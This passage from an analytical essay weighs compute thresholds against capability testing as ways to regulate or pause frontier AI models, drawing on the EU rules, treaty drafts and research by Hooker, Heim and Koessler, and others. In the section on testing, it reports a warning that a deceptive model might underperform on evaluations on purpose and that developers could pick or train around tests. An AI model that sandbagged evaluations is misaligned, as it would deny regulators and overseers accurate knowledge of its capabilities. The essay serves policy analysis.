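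The MIRI draft counts only the student's training, so the model would be below the 10^24 FLOP limit. The EU also counts the computing that produced the text, for a total of 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below its threshold. Aguirre would add the teacher's training, for a total of about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest of the three totals is more than 70 times the smallest.

The EU could still classify the student model as a systemic risk on other evidence, such as the benchmarks that Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* mentions. A treaty with only a compute limit would not allow this.

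### The dispute over compute as a filter

Hooker's 2024 essay is the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments never justified choosing 10^25 and 10^26. A threshold treats two models trained with the same compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. She also complains that the rules include no method for counting ensembles, in which several models work together, or products that pass a request through a chain of models.

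She cites a public leaderboard on which the average score of the best small models rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She also notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These examples are better arguments against a parameter limit than against a compute limit, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests.

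At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which summarised her case for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. As an AI developer, Cohere wasn't a neutral party, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the main reply in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agree that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They still think compute is the best first filter, because a company can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it without seeing the company's secrets. A company that reduces compute to evade a threshold also normally ends up with a worse model.

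Their argument depends on what regulators do after the filter. A model above the threshold should be subject to notification and tests, and regulators should use the results to decide which restrictions it needs. If the model proves harmless, the developer should be able to drop the precautions. The EU's rebuttable presumption is close to this. Miotti's treaty, by contrast, bans models on the compute figure alone.

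Heim and Koessler also write that stricter requirements should generally come with higher thresholds, so that they affect fewer models. The halt treaties do the reverse: the MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 operations, while California requires paperwork above 10^26. Uncertainty about where the danger starts may justify the low limit, but Scher and colleagues can't use the argument for compute as a filter to support making it the final test.

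Research since then has strengthened parts of both arguments. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted them so that

score(m, b) ≈ σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The original GPT-4 gets an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 gets 2.09 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet its ability is higher by about as much as the best models improve in a year.

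That is a problem for the claim in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It is less of a problem for Heim and Koessler, who predicted only that improvements after the main training run wouldn't let a model overtake others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. None of the test products clearly contradicts that prediction. R1 beat GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute, but that gap is less than one order of magnitude, and R1 also benefited from almost two more years of improvements in methods.

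I think Hooker is right that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, and Heim and Koessler are right that no other measure works as well before training. Heim and Koessler's point is hard to dispute for a ban on new training, but it matters much less when deciding whether people may keep using a finished chatbot, because somebody can test a model that already exists.

### Testing what a model can do

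A capability threshold doesn't change as training becomes more efficient, because it depends on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A treaty could set the threshold using the scale by Ho and colleagues. If it banned every model scoring above GPT-4's 1.60, the small and cheap GPT-4o-mini would be illegal at 1.66, though a gap that small may be a measurement error. Grok 4, at 2.51, would be far over the limit.

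But a general score can hide the specific ability a regulator is worried about. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. A treaty aimed at cyberattacks or biological weapons would need separate tests of the abilities relevant to each.

So far, developers have run most of the tests themselves. OpenAI wrote its own definition of "Critical", tested GPT-6 Astra and announced in September 2026 that the model had reached that level in cybersecurity. It then decided what should follow and sold the model with restrictions on its cyber abilities. A treaty that banned models at this level would have kept Astra out of ChatGPT.

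If the finding had meant a ban, OpenAI would also have had a strong reason not to make it. Heim and Koessler warn that companies can choose convenient tests or train a model to do badly on them, and that a deceptive model might underperform on purpose. OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing an unwelcome result, but the announcement hurt the company much less than a ban would have.

The rating also can't be used to compare companies, because OpenAI doesn't publish one for Grok 4 or Claude Fable 5. A public authority could test every model in the same way, and the US government's classified cyber test is a step toward that.

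Better testers wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may still be of little help in a laboratory. He suggests more persuasive tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be slow, and the organisers would need a harmless substitute for the weapon.

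Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that a model is safe. OpenAI would then have to keep Astra offline while the evidence was unclear, whereas Astra would stay online if the government had to prove it dangerous.

Timing is a more basic problem because a regulator can't test a model before it exists, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of ability unreliable. If a finished model fails the test, deleting it would not remove the doubts Barnett describes about hidden copies.

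Testing unfinished versions during the run would help. Companies can decide when to test by using effective compute, a measure that combines the operations performed with gains in efficiency. In principle, this measure would also correct for drift. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it yet, because there is no agreed way to calculate it and publishing the figures could reveal a company's methods.

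A model may also do better after release, when people find better prompts or connect it to new tools. Heim and Koessler recommend repeating the tests periodically, though not after every small change. If a ban on use were based on capability, a chatbot that was legal at launch could become illegal six months later without any change to its parameters. OpenAI could then move ChatGPT's users to an older model, but downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120B would stay in use. Tests of open-weight models therefore need a larger safety margin.

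### Combining the tests

Each test has different flaws, so many proposals use more than one. Heim and Koessler prefer a compute threshold followed by capability tests. Under this combination, the developer of a harmless model above 10^25 FLOP would spend some time and money on testing but could keep selling the model. The combination would still miss dangerous models that use too little compute to be tested, and dangerous models that pass the tests. R1 shows how strong a model below 10^25 FLOP can be, and distillation makes such models easier to build.

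A rule can also apply when a model meets any one of several criteria. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed criteria that include compute of 10^25 FLOP, the number of parameters, and whether developers expect the model's capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. If meeting one of these is enough, the rule would cover R1 despite its low compute, provided somebody correctly predicted its capabilities before training, which PauseAI acknowledges is difficult. It would also stop many harmless models, since almost any useful new chatbot would now exceed GPT-4.

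Heim and Koessler also suggest adding the number of users to the definition, which would cover a cheap model with a huge audience, such as GPT-5.6 Luna. That test doesn't work before a model is released, or for a model that a company keeps for its own research, because there are no users to count.

Hooker's alternative is an index of several measures, with extra scrutiny for roughly the top 5 to 10% of models each year. This is sensible for audits, because the workload stays predictable and the limit adjusts automatically, but it would work very badly for a ban. Some models would always be in the top 10%, however harmless they were, and if governments removed them, the next-best models would take their place. Repeated every year, the rule would eventually ban models at GPT-4's level, and then weaker ones. If the rule instead applied only to new training, developers could keep raising the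 frontier by staying just behind the leaders.

A compute figure can also make a vague definition easier to apply. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* discusses adding one to policies that refer only to "advanced systems" or "dangerous capabilities". The American bill could, for example, rule out prison over a superintelligent system unless its training took at least 10^25 operations. A student fine-tuning gpt-oss-120B would then know that she did not risk prison. But the threshold would also exempt any small model that really was superintelligent, and that exemption would grow more dangerous as training became more efficient.

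The second table suggests a simpler arrangement in which each activity has its own test. Governments could limit new training by compute, because that is what they can measure in advance. They could decide on updates and continued use by testing the finished model, and leave companionship, privacy and children's safety to product rules. Under this system OpenAI could not train another Astra, but it could keep the present one in ChatGPT if independent testers cleared it, and repair it when they found a fault. The most serious remaining error would be clearing a model that later proved able to do dangerous research when someone gave it enough chips and time.
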